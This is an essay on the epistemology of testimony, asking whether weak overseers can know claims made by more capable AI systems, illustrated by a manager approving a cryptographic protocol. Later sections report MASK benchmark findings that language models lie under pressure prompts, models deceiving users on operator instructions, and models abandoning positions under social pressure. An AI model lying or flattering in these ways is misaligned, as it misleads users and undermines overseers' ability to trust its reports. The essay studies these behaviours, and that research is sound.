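# Whether weak overseers can know what stronger AI systems tell them

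## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who supervise AI systems increasingly have to accept claims they could not have established themselves. Philosophers have long studied a similar situation among humans under the heading of testimony, which means telling someone that something is so, in speech or writing, as a basis for their believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* applies the term whenever one person tells something to another, not only in court. The question here is whether someone who accepts a claim from a more capable AI system, together with the system's explanation, comes to know that the claim is true.

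Suppose a manager who is not a cryptographer has to decide whether her company's new messaging protocol can go live. She asks an AI system whether the protocol is safe. It answers that the protocol "is secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack" and explains why. She finds no fault in the explanation and believes the answer.

In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker submits ciphertexts (encrypted messages), sees what they decrypt to, and uses the results to choose the next ones. He may submit any ciphertext except the one he wants to read. A scheme is secure against this attack if he still has no practical way to learn anything about the target message except, roughly, its length. The definition doesn't cover stolen keys or attackers who time how long the server takes to reply.

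Between the manager and the system lies an expertise gap: a difference in competence such that she could not have established its claim alone.

### What the manager may have gained

If the answer is true, the manager may have gained any of four things, and she can have each without the next.

- She may have a true belief. She could get that much from a system that returns "secure" for every protocol anyone submits. If hers happens to be secure, she is right by accident.
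- She may know that the sentence is true. Imagine a trustworthy Finnish friend who points to a line in a Finnish newspaper and tells you that it is true. You now know that the line is true, but you do not know that the harbour has frozen, which is what the line means. The manager might likewise know that the system's sentence is true and have almost no idea what it means.
- She may know the proposition that the sentence expresses. A proposition is what a sentence says, which can be true or false and which different people can believe. In this case she grasps what the attacker may do and what he cannot find out, and she knows on good authority that the protocol withstands him. She could still be unable to name the part of the design that stops him.
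- She may understand why the proposition holds, which shows in an ability to draw consequences and answer new questions. Say an engineer wants to drop the integrity check on incoming messages to save time. A manager with understanding could work out that an attacker might then alter the target ciphertext slightly, submit the altered copy, and learn something from the result.

It is disputed how well a person must understand the words of a sentence before she knows the proposition it expresses, and not just that the sentence is true. This question accounts for much of the difficulty in the manager's case.

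### Knowledge, luck and defeaters

Knowledge here means true belief that is grounded well enough not to be true by luck, and warrant is whatever provides that grounding. Knowledge requires truth, so if the protocol has a flaw, nobody knows that it is secure, however good their reasons. It also requires belief, so a manager who signs the approval form while privately doubting the answer does not know that it is correct.

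A belief can be true and well supported, yet fall short of knowledge because it is true only by luck. In a 1963 paper, the philosopher Edmund Gettier described a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, without realising it. His belief was true and his reasons were good, but he did not know. The same could happen to the manager. Suppose the system confuses her protocol with an older one of nearly the same name, recalls a sound security proof for the older one, and tells her that hers is secure. If her protocol also happens to be secure, she has a true belief, and perhaps an excellent reason to trust the system, but she does not know that the protocol is secure.

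People can also lose knowledge when they receive information that removes their warrant for a belief. Such information is called a defeater. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, both camps agree that a hearer isn't justified in believing a speaker if she has a defeater that nothing else she knows can counter.

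A defeater need not show that the belief is false, and it may undermine one belief but not a related one. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the written paper. Anyone who had trusted the written argument because of the certificate lost that reason to trust it. The finding did less to undermine the belief that the problem has a solution, since Hansen thinks that the code does reflect one.

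High probability is also different from knowledge. Suppose someone holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and a single winner. Before the draw, the probability that her ticket will lose is 0.999999, but most philosophers would say that she does not know it will lose. If a probability above some threshold were enough for knowledge, she could know that each ticket will lose, and from this she could know that no ticket will win, which is false. Yet she can learn that she lost by reading the result in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint results more often than once in a million. A common but contested explanation is that the printed result depends on which ticket won, while the odds were the same whichever ticket was going to win.

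A good success rate is therefore not enough to establish that the manager knows her protocol is secure. She needs the system's answer to depend on the facts about that protocol. If she knew only that 99 in 100 protocols from this supplier are secure, she would be in the same position as the ticket-holder. She is closer to the newspaper reader if the system has examined her protocol and would probably have answered differently had there been a flaw.

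### Why people count as knowing what experts tell them

We ordinarily say that people can know things they have only learned from others. Patients know their diagnoses, and most people know that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen any of the studies. *Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), gives the standard account of how this can be reasonable. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a proposition p, and a layperson, B, has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, for instance because B can tell that A has carried out the long inquiry the question requires. Hardwig argues that B then has good reason to believe p, even if B has not made the inquiry, could never become competent to make it, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence, and perhaps cannot even understand it.

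Hardwig argues for this mainly from the consequences of denying it. People in any complex society collectively know far more than one person could check. If it were irrational to believe something on an expert's authority, most of what they believe would be irrational, and they would become less rational as their society learned more. Hardwig also thinks that someone who insisted on thinking for themselves about everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

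Hardwig adds a more debatable claim, that B's reasons are not evidence for p at all. He argues that the case for p is no stronger after B hears about A's evidence than it was before, and that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. But a good cryptographer's word surely makes a protocol's security more likely to a manager who knows nothing else about it. Hardwig anticipates this objection and replies that most of his argument survives as long as B's reasons depend on A's. This weaker claim is easier to defend. If nobody the manager relies on, directly or indirectly, has evidence about the protocol, her reasons for trusting them, however sensible, do not connect her to the truth about it.

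All this concerns rational belief, and knowledge requires more. To address knowledge, Hardwig describes a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five regional groups then measured some 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors could not have explained how a given number in the paper was obtained. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it. Hardwig argues that if such a paper contains knowledge, then either individuals can know "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without full understanding, or only the community knows, and each member may say "we know" but not "I know". He leaves the choice to the reader. The first option fits the way people talk about diagnoses and lung cancer, and it is more favourable for the manager.

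This does not fully settle the manager's case, though. Hardwig also imagines hearing from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, while having no idea what a quark is or what counts as fundamental. He calls the idea that he could know this paradoxical, but does not say directly whether he could. It is safer to say only that he knows the physicist's sentence is true. Whether he knows more than that depends on what it takes to have the proposition in mind. The manager may understand "adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack" no better than Hardwig understands "quark".

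*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) starts from the dependence on experts that Hardwig describes and asks what could justify trust in AI systems as sources. Some scholars deny that such systems have justified beliefs, but the paper sets that dispute aside and looks at what the systems do. Hardwig's account is harder to extend from human experts to AI than it may seem. He allows a layperson to reject an expert's word on grounds of bias or bad faith, and he observes that these faults matter less among peers, who test each other's arguments and expose them. The layperson relies on that testing without seeing it. An AI system that surpasses every human expert may have no human peers to test its arguments, and the paper lists the obsolescence of human peer review as a potential danger.

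### Overseers and systems more capable than they are

An overseer is a person, or a weaker AI system, who must judge the output of a more capable system. Scalable oversight is the research problem of making that judgement dependable. The term once meant making good use of scarce human attention in training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that by 2022 researchers were using it for the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Proposed methods include giving the overseer more computing power and having two strong systems debate in front of it, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that these might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also finds no documented case of a leading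 AI company using such protocols in production.

A recent case in mathematical physics illustrates the gap. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. Proving existence means showing that the theory is rigorous mathematics, and it is one part of a well-known prize problem. Five physicists examined the claim and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They relied instead on a Lean version of about a million lines.

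The five still had to check whether the definitions in the code match the standard ones, which no computer had done. They describe this work in Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a series of public statements. By 25 November they had reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a little too weak to show that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed. Peter Woit of Columbia University, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, written just after the release of the code, objects that the official description of the prize problem expressly excludes existence proofs of this weak type. He disputes what the theorem establishes but does not claim to have found a false step. So even specialists can be nearly certain that a formal statement is true without fully understanding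 why, and while others in their field dispute what it establishes.

### Why agreement is not enough

An overseer needs more than a correct answer. If the protocol is secure, the company's messages are equally safe whether the manager knew that or guessed. But the company consults her because nobody has a separate way to tell whether the protocol is secure, and her approval is useful only if it depends on whether it is.

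Suppose that 90 per cent of such protocols are secure. If the system's explanations are so persuasive that the manager approves 95 per cent of both the secure protocols and the flawed ones, an approved protocol still has a 90 per cent chance of being secure, so her approval provides no evidence that a protocol is secure. If she approves 95 per cent of the secure ones but only 5 per cent of the flawed ones, the chance rises to 0.855/(0.855 + 0.005), or about 99.4 per cent, though she may feel equally convinced in both cases.

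Something like the first situation can arise whenever the reader cannot follow the material. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers, largely the work of an unreleased model, on 372 open mathematical problems. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that several were soon retracted or amended, and that one mathematician who looked up a favourite problem found the paper unintelligible. A reader who simply agreed with the whole batch would have agreed with the faulty papers as readily as with the sound ones.

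The manager may also misunderstand the claim she accepts. If she takes "secure" to mean that no outsider will ever read the company's messages, she may see no need to guard the keys. The system's sentence was true and she accepted it, but she came to believe something else, and that belief guides the deployment. Her colleagues will rely on her word.

Whether she knows the very thing that the system asserted, and can use it, turns on six conditions, which follow the claim from the system to her:

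- what the system has to supply as a source, and whether it must itself know what it says;
- what entitles her to accept the word of a system whose competence she cannot judge directly;
- what the explanation adds, given that a clear explanation can accompany a false answer;
- whether some procedure for checking, such as a debate between two systems, would expose a false claim that she could not refute alone;
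- whether the proposition she comes to believe is the one the system asserted;
- what use she can make of it afterwards, in new cases and when circumstances change.

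## Whether the speaker must know what it says

The system has told the manager that her protocol is secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. Suppose this is true, and she believes it because the system said so. If a human cryptographer had told her, most people would say that she knows it, and would assume that the cryptographer knew it too. It is much less clear that an AI system knows anything. If it doesn't, whether the manager can still know that her protocol is secure depends on what a speaker has to contribute when a hearer takes the speaker's word.

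### Knowledge, reliable statements or an assurance

The traditional answer is the transmission view, on which a hearer gains testimonial knowledge only if the speaker, or someone earlier in the chain, has it. In *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, Graham and Bachman (2019) compare this to asking someone else to pay your bar tab, which won't work if they have no money either. They separate the claim that the speaker's knowledge is necessary from the claim that it is enough. Timothy Williamson makes both claims. He holds that, in normal circumstances, a speaker who asserts something puts the hearer in a position to know it if, and only if, the speaker knows it. Tyler Burge holds that someone who acquires a belief in the normal way from people who know it comes to know it as well. Elizabeth Fricker, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a reason why the speaker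 must know. A hearer who takes a speaker at face value believes that the speaker knows, and bases their own belief on that one.

Jennifer Lackey denies that a speaker must know what it says for a hearer to learn it. On her statement view, the hearer's knowledge depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, whatever the speaker believes. Roughly, a statement is reliable if the speaker would not easily have made it had it been false.

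On Peter Graham's related account, speakers convey information rather than knowledge. The two accounts differ on one of Graham's own cases. Alan sees blue skies as yellow and uses "blue" to mean yellow. When a friend in Chicago calls to ask about the weather in Malibu, Alan says that the sky is blue. The friend comes to believe that it is blue, and would not have taken Alan to say so if it weren't. Strictly, Alan has stated that the sky is yellow, so there is no reliable statement that it is blue. On Graham's account, the friend still knows that the sky is blue, because the whole channel from the sky to the friend's belief is reliable.

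The assurance view, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend, treats telling as something like promising. The speaker takes responsibility for the truth of the claim and asks the hearer to trust her. Hinchman describes telling people things as "inviting them to believe you, not merely what you say". Someone who secretly reads a cryptographer's notebook may find good evidence that a protocol is secure, but the cryptographer has not assured her of it. If he tells her that it is secure, she is entitled to hold him responsible for the truth of that claim.

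But an assurance can be sincere and still worthless. A salesman who guarantees every protocol he sells takes responsibility for all of them, but he would guarantee a protocol whether or not it was secure. So the assurance view must also require the speaker to be reliable or to know what it says. The view adds an explanation of why a hearer may feel let down, and not just mistaken, when the claim is false.

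### The teacher and the consistent liar

Lackey's best-known counterexample to the transmission view concerns Mrs Smith, who teaches at a Catholic elementary school. The school requires its teachers to cover evolution and to keep their beliefs about it to themselves. Mrs Smith is a devout creationist, but she reads reliable sources, writes accurate notes and teaches from them. Her pupils believe her and seem to come to know what she tells them, although she does not know it herself because she does not believe it.

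In Lackey's other case, Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her lie about the wild animals she sees. Her surgeon can't repair it, so he creates another lesion that makes her misperceive animals in a way that cancels out the lies. Nearly every time she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and then tells people that she saw a deer. Her reports are almost always right, though she doesn't believe them. Lackey thinks that a man who believes her report knows that there was a deer nearby.

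The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three ways to defend the transmission view against such cases.

- Its defenders can deny that the hearer knows. Robert Audi objects that Mrs Smith's pupils are taking the word of someone who will deceive them when her job requires it, and he doubts that such a source can give them knowledge.
- They can argue that the speaker does know. This is hard to maintain about Mrs Smith or Bertha, but it has some force in a case of Sanford Goldberg's. Mary sees a milk carton in her friend Frank's fridge and tells her son that there is milk. Frank usually leaves an empty carton there, but today it has milk in it, and he is in the kitchen and would have corrected her if it hadn't. Goldberg says that the son knows and Mary does not. A defender can answer that once Frank has let the remark pass, Mary's belief is as safe as her son's, so both of them know.
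- They can deny that the hearer's belief rests on the speaker's testimony. Perhaps the school board is the real testifier and Mrs Smith only passes on its lesson. Perhaps Bertha's hearer uses her reports as a sign, in the way that people predict the weather from the behaviour of animals.

The comparison with signs doesn't fit the cases well. Someone who predicts rain from the behaviour of cows has noticed that the two go together. Bertha's hearer knows nothing about her lesions and hasn't worked out any correlation; he just believes her. Graham and Bachman report an argument for this point. Suppose one hearer relies on an ordinary, honest speaker, and another has a mind exactly like his but a speaker like Mrs Smith. Since the hearers' minds are the same, if the first is relying on his speaker, the second is too.

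Fricker's argument better supports the claim that the hearer doesn't know. If the pupils believe their teacher because they assume she knows her subject, their belief rests on a falsehood. But people can sometimes gain knowledge from a false belief. A host who counts 53 guests when there are 52 still knows that 100 chairs will be enough. And not every hearer assumes that the speaker knows. The manager may have no opinion on whether AI systems know things, and may believe only that this one usually gets such questions right.

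It is also hard to accept that the pupils remain ignorant, because their knowledge of biology would then depend on a teacher's private religious opinions, which don't affect what they hear in class. Bertha's case is less convincing, since anyone who found out how she arrives at her reports would probably stop trusting them.

The example of Mrs Smith may not refute the transmission view anyway, because her notes come from biologists who know the theory of evolution. The knowledge is present earlier in the chain and only skips her. Graham therefore changed the example. Mr Jones is another creationist teacher who keeps his views to himself, and he has a sophisticated understanding of the fossil record. On a field trip he finds a fossil, works out that the animal lived on that spot millions of years ago, and tells his pupils. He doesn't believe this himself, because he doesn't believe the earth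 is that old. So if anyone knows this fact, his pupils are the first to know it.

Burge replies that the knowledge is spread along the chain, because other people know what fossils show and Mr Jones applies what they know. Other defenders weaken the transmission view to require only that the speaker be in a position to know, or have the justification that knowledge would need. These replies handle the cases of both teachers, but Graham and Bachman point out that the replies struggle with Bertha and Alan, who do not even have good grounds for the truth.

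An AI system can be in the position of either teacher. If the manager had asked about a long-established encryption scheme, cryptographers would already have known the answer, and the system would have learned it from their writing. The system could then be like Mrs Smith, and on the strict transmission view the manager could know the answer even if the system has no beliefs. But the manager's protocol is new and nobody has analysed it, so the system is like Mr Jones. Cryptographers know the definitions and the methods of proof, but no human knows the conclusion. On the strict transmission view, the manager can then know it only if the system itself does. This stricter condition applies to new questions, which are where an overseer most needs help.

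### Machines as sources of testimony

The encyclopedia also discusses Christopher Green's example of a phone call from your credit card company reporting suspicious activity on your account. The voice is a computer's, but you can't tell. Green thinks you can learn from the call what you would have learned from an employee.

Of the three defences, denying that the hearer knows looks hopeless here, since people clearly do get knowledge from machines. Saying that the machine knows is also difficult, at least if belief requires conscious experience. The defender's best option is to say that a machine cannot testify, so the hearer's belief is not testimonial. Green replies that if two beliefs have the same content and the same standing as knowledge, come from the same ability in the hearer, and feel the same to her, epistemologists should treat them as having the same kind of basis.

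Lackey doesn't extend her view to machines. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, notes that Lackey reserves testimony for persons, who have intentions, desires and motives. She requires this in addition to reliability, which a machine could have. Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated still has her basis for believing what it says. Both exclude machines from testimony, but neither gives much reason to think that a hearer is worse off for relying on one.

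Freiman traces the exclusion to three assumptions about testifiers: they must intend to testify, others must be able to judge them as responsible agents, and they must be possible objects of trust. He does not challenge these assumptions for human testimony, but proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for output that has propositional content, that a system generates and delivers without direct human involvement, and that strikes the recipient as similar to a human's. The manager's answer meets all three conditions. A false answer from a careless system would meet them too, so classifying output as AI-testimony does not establish whether anyone can know things from it.

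Writers disagree about whether a new category is worth having. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (Weng Hong, 2026) defends AI testimony but argues that it needs no intermediate notion of "quasi-testimony". In his master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that revising the concepts does much to answer people's actual questions. He would keep testimony for humans and reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, the way scientists reason from a model, while keeping track of where AI systems differ from humans.

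In *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, Graham says that a belief rests on testimony in the strict sense only when the speaker intends the hearer to believe something partly because the hearer recognises that intention, and the hearer accepts what the speaker says. But he thinks the epistemology of testimony covers a wider class of "comprehension-based beliefs", which people form by understanding what they take someone to have said. The manager's belief belongs to this class whether or not the system intends anything. We can therefore ask what makes the belief knowledge without first deciding whether an AI system can testify.

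### Whether language models assert

On the assurance view, if giving an assurance requires a speaker who can answer for what it says, it matters a good deal whether an AI system makes assertions or only produces sentences that look like them.

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for an AI system to make assertions. The system's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that their purpose is to be true or informative, and other agents must be able to sanction the system for what it says. A language model that has had only its initial training on text does not meet the first requirement, because its outputs serve only to continue a text in a probable way. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that such models still cannot be sanctioned.

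According to the argument about sanctions, as Williams and Bayne (2024) explain it in *Chatting with Bots*, hearers have to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker has to be sensitive to this, and losing credibility has to be bad for the speaker. People keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and training on human feedback makes models sensitive to such judgements in a way. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a bad reputation could damage. They compare chatbots to an imaginary thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say that it had made assertions or that its users had punished it.

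Sceptics also argue, as Williams and Bayne report, that chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, and cannot represent what their hearers think. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models are epistemic agents of any kind. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words and word fragments, in which the model samples each next step from probabilities it learned from human writing. They argue that nothing in this process aims at truth, and that it produces true and false continuations in the same way. On this view, the manager has received plausible text from a system that has no view about her protocol, has no reputation at stake, and will bear no consequences if she relies on it and loses her customers' data.

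However, chatbots do much of what we expect of people who make assertions. Williams and Bayne observe that chatbots defend their claims when challenged, give reasons, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and retract claims that turn out to lack support. They also switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have some features of assertion and others only in part. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may not meet every condition for assertion, but she is on the way to meeting them.

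This is a reasonable description of current systems, but it does little to support the assurance view. Partial understanding and something like belief may be enough for partial assertion, but a share of responsibility that nobody can enforce may not amount to an assurance. If the manager complains to the system, it may apologise, but it has no further obligation to her.

Perhaps a human is responsible for the claim. Philip Nickel, whose view Williams and Bayne discuss, compares machine speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request, even though his daughter says the words. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's role, because no human decided on or endorsed the particular sentence. The idea works better where an organisation adopts everything its system says, as a police department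 might adopt the fines its system issues. If the developer had promised in the manager's contract to vouch for each security verdict, she would have the developer's assurance, not the system's. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies cannot close the gap in responsibility. He concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility so that it applies to them.

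A hearer may still be able to learn from what a system produces. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the reply that the attitudes behind an assertion may play no part in how hearers get knowledge from it. If so, the arguments about the concept of assertion do not settle whether hearers can get knowledge from a machine's "quasi-assertion" in the same way.

### Instruments that argue

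Someone who doubts that machines have minds can still accept that people learn from them. People learn the temperature from thermometers, which have no beliefs and no reputation to lose. Mallory (2023) argues that chatbots can give us knowledge much as measuring devices do, and that talking to them is a kind of make-believe. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further and denies that the outputs mean anything, because the models lack the necessary intentions, but it still allows that people can use them to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge.

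Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, examines how far AI systems can be compared to instruments. On Ernest Sosa's account, a belief from an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user has some non-arbitrary ground for assuming so, such as a record of good results. This account does not exclude AI systems. But an instrument's reading needs interpretation. No clock is perfectly accurate, so sensible people read 1:55:06 as "about 1:55". A conversational system instead produces sentences that a user can simply believe.

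Iizuka therefore classifies beliefs by what the recipient does with the output. Someone who takes it at face value treats the system as a testifier, and someone who interprets it treats the system as an instrument. If the manager reads the answer and concludes that her protocol is secure, she is treating the system as a testifier. She would be treating it as an instrument if she thought, "When this system says 'secure', it has usually found none of the common flaws."

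This is a useful way to describe the manager, but it doesn't establish whether something that gives reasons is still only an instrument. A program that prints a proof in a formal language also gives reasons, yet mathematicians use it as a tool. A more relevant difference is that a thermometer, even when it is wrong, cannot choose a reading for its effect on the person looking at it. Billy Wheeler, whose view Iizuka reports, suggests that the ability to deceive or withhold information depending on the situation makes something a testifier. In 2024 Iizuka doubted that widely available systems such as ChatGPT had this ability. Experiments published the following year suggest that many language models have it.

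If so, a system that argues is harder to trust than a thermometer. We check a thermometer against better ones and expect it to keep working as it did during the test. But when a system's statements vary with the situation, a good record in one setting may be weak evidence of how it will do in another. The system can also persuade us with an unsound argument. We can still think of it as an instrument, but then we have to count honesty as part of its reliability.

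### Evidence on belief and sincerity

Some evidence suggests that language models have states that resemble beliefs. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark (2024) examined the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text) of two LLaMA models. Marks and Tegmark found directions in the activations that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activations along these directions, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa. At least for these models, this is evidence against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models process truth and falsehood alike. But it is far from enough to show that a model believes its answer to a hard question about cryptography. Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that researchers still disagree about whether the models'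 success reflects human-like capacities or shallow pattern matching.

Sincerity is easier to measure with a minimal definition of belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses one, comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private. Each starts from a simple factual proposition, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Neutral prompts then ask the model about the same proposition three times, with two further questions, asked indirectly, if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. Evasive answers do not count as lies, nor do cases where the model has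 no consistent belief.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. In their main table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63.0 per cent. GPT-4o lied on 44.5 per cent. No model in their comparison was explicitly honest more than 46 per cent of the time. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). So a developer cannot assume that a system will become more honest as it becomes more knowledgeable.

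Ren and colleagues wrote the prompts to induce lying, so the rates do not show how often models lie in ordinary use. Another language model judged what each answer claimed, and the resulting labels agreed with human ones 86.4 per cent of the time on a sample of 150. The benchmark relies on the prompts to create an intent to deceive and does not check for that intent separately. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

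A sceptic can also accept every result but deny that the models are lying, because on this view they have no beliefs and only produce different sentences in different contexts. An overseer has the same problem either way, because the answer she gets may depend on something other than the truth.

Although the manager's question was neutral, like the researcher's, she may not be able to see all the pressure on the system. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure prompt in MASK. In one, the system prompt, which contains an operator's instructions to the model, privately supplies the facts and encourages the model to give the user a false account. If the company that designed her protocol also runs the system, it could have told the system to reassure customers.

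The pressure can also come from the user. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that models abandoned well-supported positions under fairly simple social pressure. If the manager replies that her chief engineer is sure the protocol is broken, and the system immediately agrees, it may have changed its belief for a bad reason or kept the belief and hidden it. MASK's results don't help to decide between the two, because it avoids prompts that claim to offer new evidence, which could change what the model believes. Either way, a position that the system gives up so easily is weak evidence that it knew the answer.

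### How the three accounts apply to the manager

The accounts disagree about two versions of the manager's case. In the first, the system has no beliefs, but it is reliable about protocols like hers and would very probably have reported any flaw. On the statement view, she can know that her protocol is secure if she meets the conditions on hearers, though Lackey would not call this testimony, because the system is not a person. On the strict transmission view, she lacks testimonial knowledge, because no one in the chain knows that this new protocol is secure. She might still have it if, as Burge suggests, knowledge can be spread along the chain. On the assurance view, no one has given her their word, except perhaps the developer. Defenders of the transmission and assurance views can still allow that she knows her protocol is secure, as someone knows the temperature from a thermometer, if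 she has reason to treat the output as a reliable sign.

On the statement view, a hearer who cannot judge the answers herself depends almost entirely on the system's reliability. Iizuka illustrates this with a calculation like the earlier one about the manager's approvals. If a system is right only 60 per cent of the time, but a hearer can tell its true statements from false ones 90 per cent of the time, a statement she believes still has about a 93 per cent chance of being true. If the manager can do no better than chance at telling them apart, her beliefs are exactly as reliable as the system's statements.

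In the other version, the system has examined the protocol and believes, with good grounds, that it is secure, but would have said so even if it had found a flaw. Lackey describes a similar case in which Jill saw an orca while boating and says so, but would have reported one anyway to promote a whale-watching business. Lackey concludes that the man who believes Jill does not come to know that she saw an orca, although Jill knows it. If this is right, a speaker's knowledge is not enough to give the listener knowledge. Defenders of the transmission view can answer that their claim concerns normal circumstances, which exclude a speaker who is ready to deceive. They may also draw a distinction that Stephen Wright's version of the case suggests, between a speaker who says something because she knows it and one who knows it but says it only because it suits her.

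How easily the system would have lied also matters. Nearly anyone would lie under some threat, yet we still learn from what people tell us. If the system would have deceived the manager only under instructions that no operator was likely to give, its statement can still be reliable. The table assumes that the motive to deceive was present when she asked.

| Account | The system is reliable but believes nothing | The system believes the claim but would have lied had there been a flaw |
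|---|---|---|
| Transmission view | No testimonial knowledge on the strict version, since nobody in the chain knows that this protocol is secure. Possibly yes if knowledge spread along the chain is enough. | The system's knowledge meets the necessary condition. Whether the manager comes to know is disputed, because its readiness to deceive makes the circumstances abnormal. |
| Statement view | She can know, because the system would probably have answered differently had there been a flaw. | She does not know, because she would have heard the same answer had there been a flaw. |
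| Assurance view | The system gives no assurance unless it can take responsibility. The developer may give one in its place. | If the system can give an assurance at all, it gives this one in bad faith, and the manager's trust is misplaced even though the claim is true. |

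## What entitles a non-expert to take a stronger system's word

A reliable system is not enough to give the manager knowledge. Someone who believed every message he received, including scams, would sometimes believe a reliable source, but few people would say he knew its message was true. The manager must also be entitled to accept the system's word, and philosophers disagree about what this requires.

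### Reasons to trust and reasons to doubt

Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think testimony is reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have an unanswered reason to doubt it.

Some reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three difficulties with this. If you check Alice's reports by asking Bill, you then have to check Bill's, and you soon have to return to Alice or find someone new. Nobody has time to confirm much of history or medicine for herself. And testimony isn't a single kind of thing, since your friends are probably more accurate about which music they like than about politics. Other reductionists ask only for reasons to trust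 this speaker on this occasion. That avoids the three difficulties, but it seems to imply that small children aren't justified in believing their parents, or travellers in believing a stranger's directions.

Non-reductionists can allow both, but critics say their view permits gullibility. Lackey imagines someone who finds a notebook that aliens dropped. It appears to be in English, and it reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to believe or doubt the report, and Lackey thinks believing it would be irrational. Some non-reductionists reply that they don't share this reaction.

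Burge argues that if a hearer understands a message and it presents something as true, she has some default entitlement to accept it, even before she learns anything about its source. His reason is that such messages normally come from a source that can reason, and reason is a guide to truth. Stronger reasons not to accept the message can remove this entitlement.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objection to Burge that an intelligible message may show that it came from a process whose purpose is to present truths, but not that the process is working properly. Burge's argument would apply equally well in a world where most speakers were badly mistaken, and it is hard to believe that people there would be entitled to trust each other. Burge could answer that we may ignore such worlds, as we ignore the possibility that we are brains in vats.

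This answer is weaker for language models. They first learn to produce probable text, so they could easily produce fluent falsehoods, and the manager would have to find out whether later training had made her model accurate. Alvin Plantinga's version of non-reductionism has a similar limit. He thinks testimony counts as evidence because human beings naturally trust one another in surroundings where people mostly tell the truth. Whether AI systems belong to those surroundings is an empirical question.

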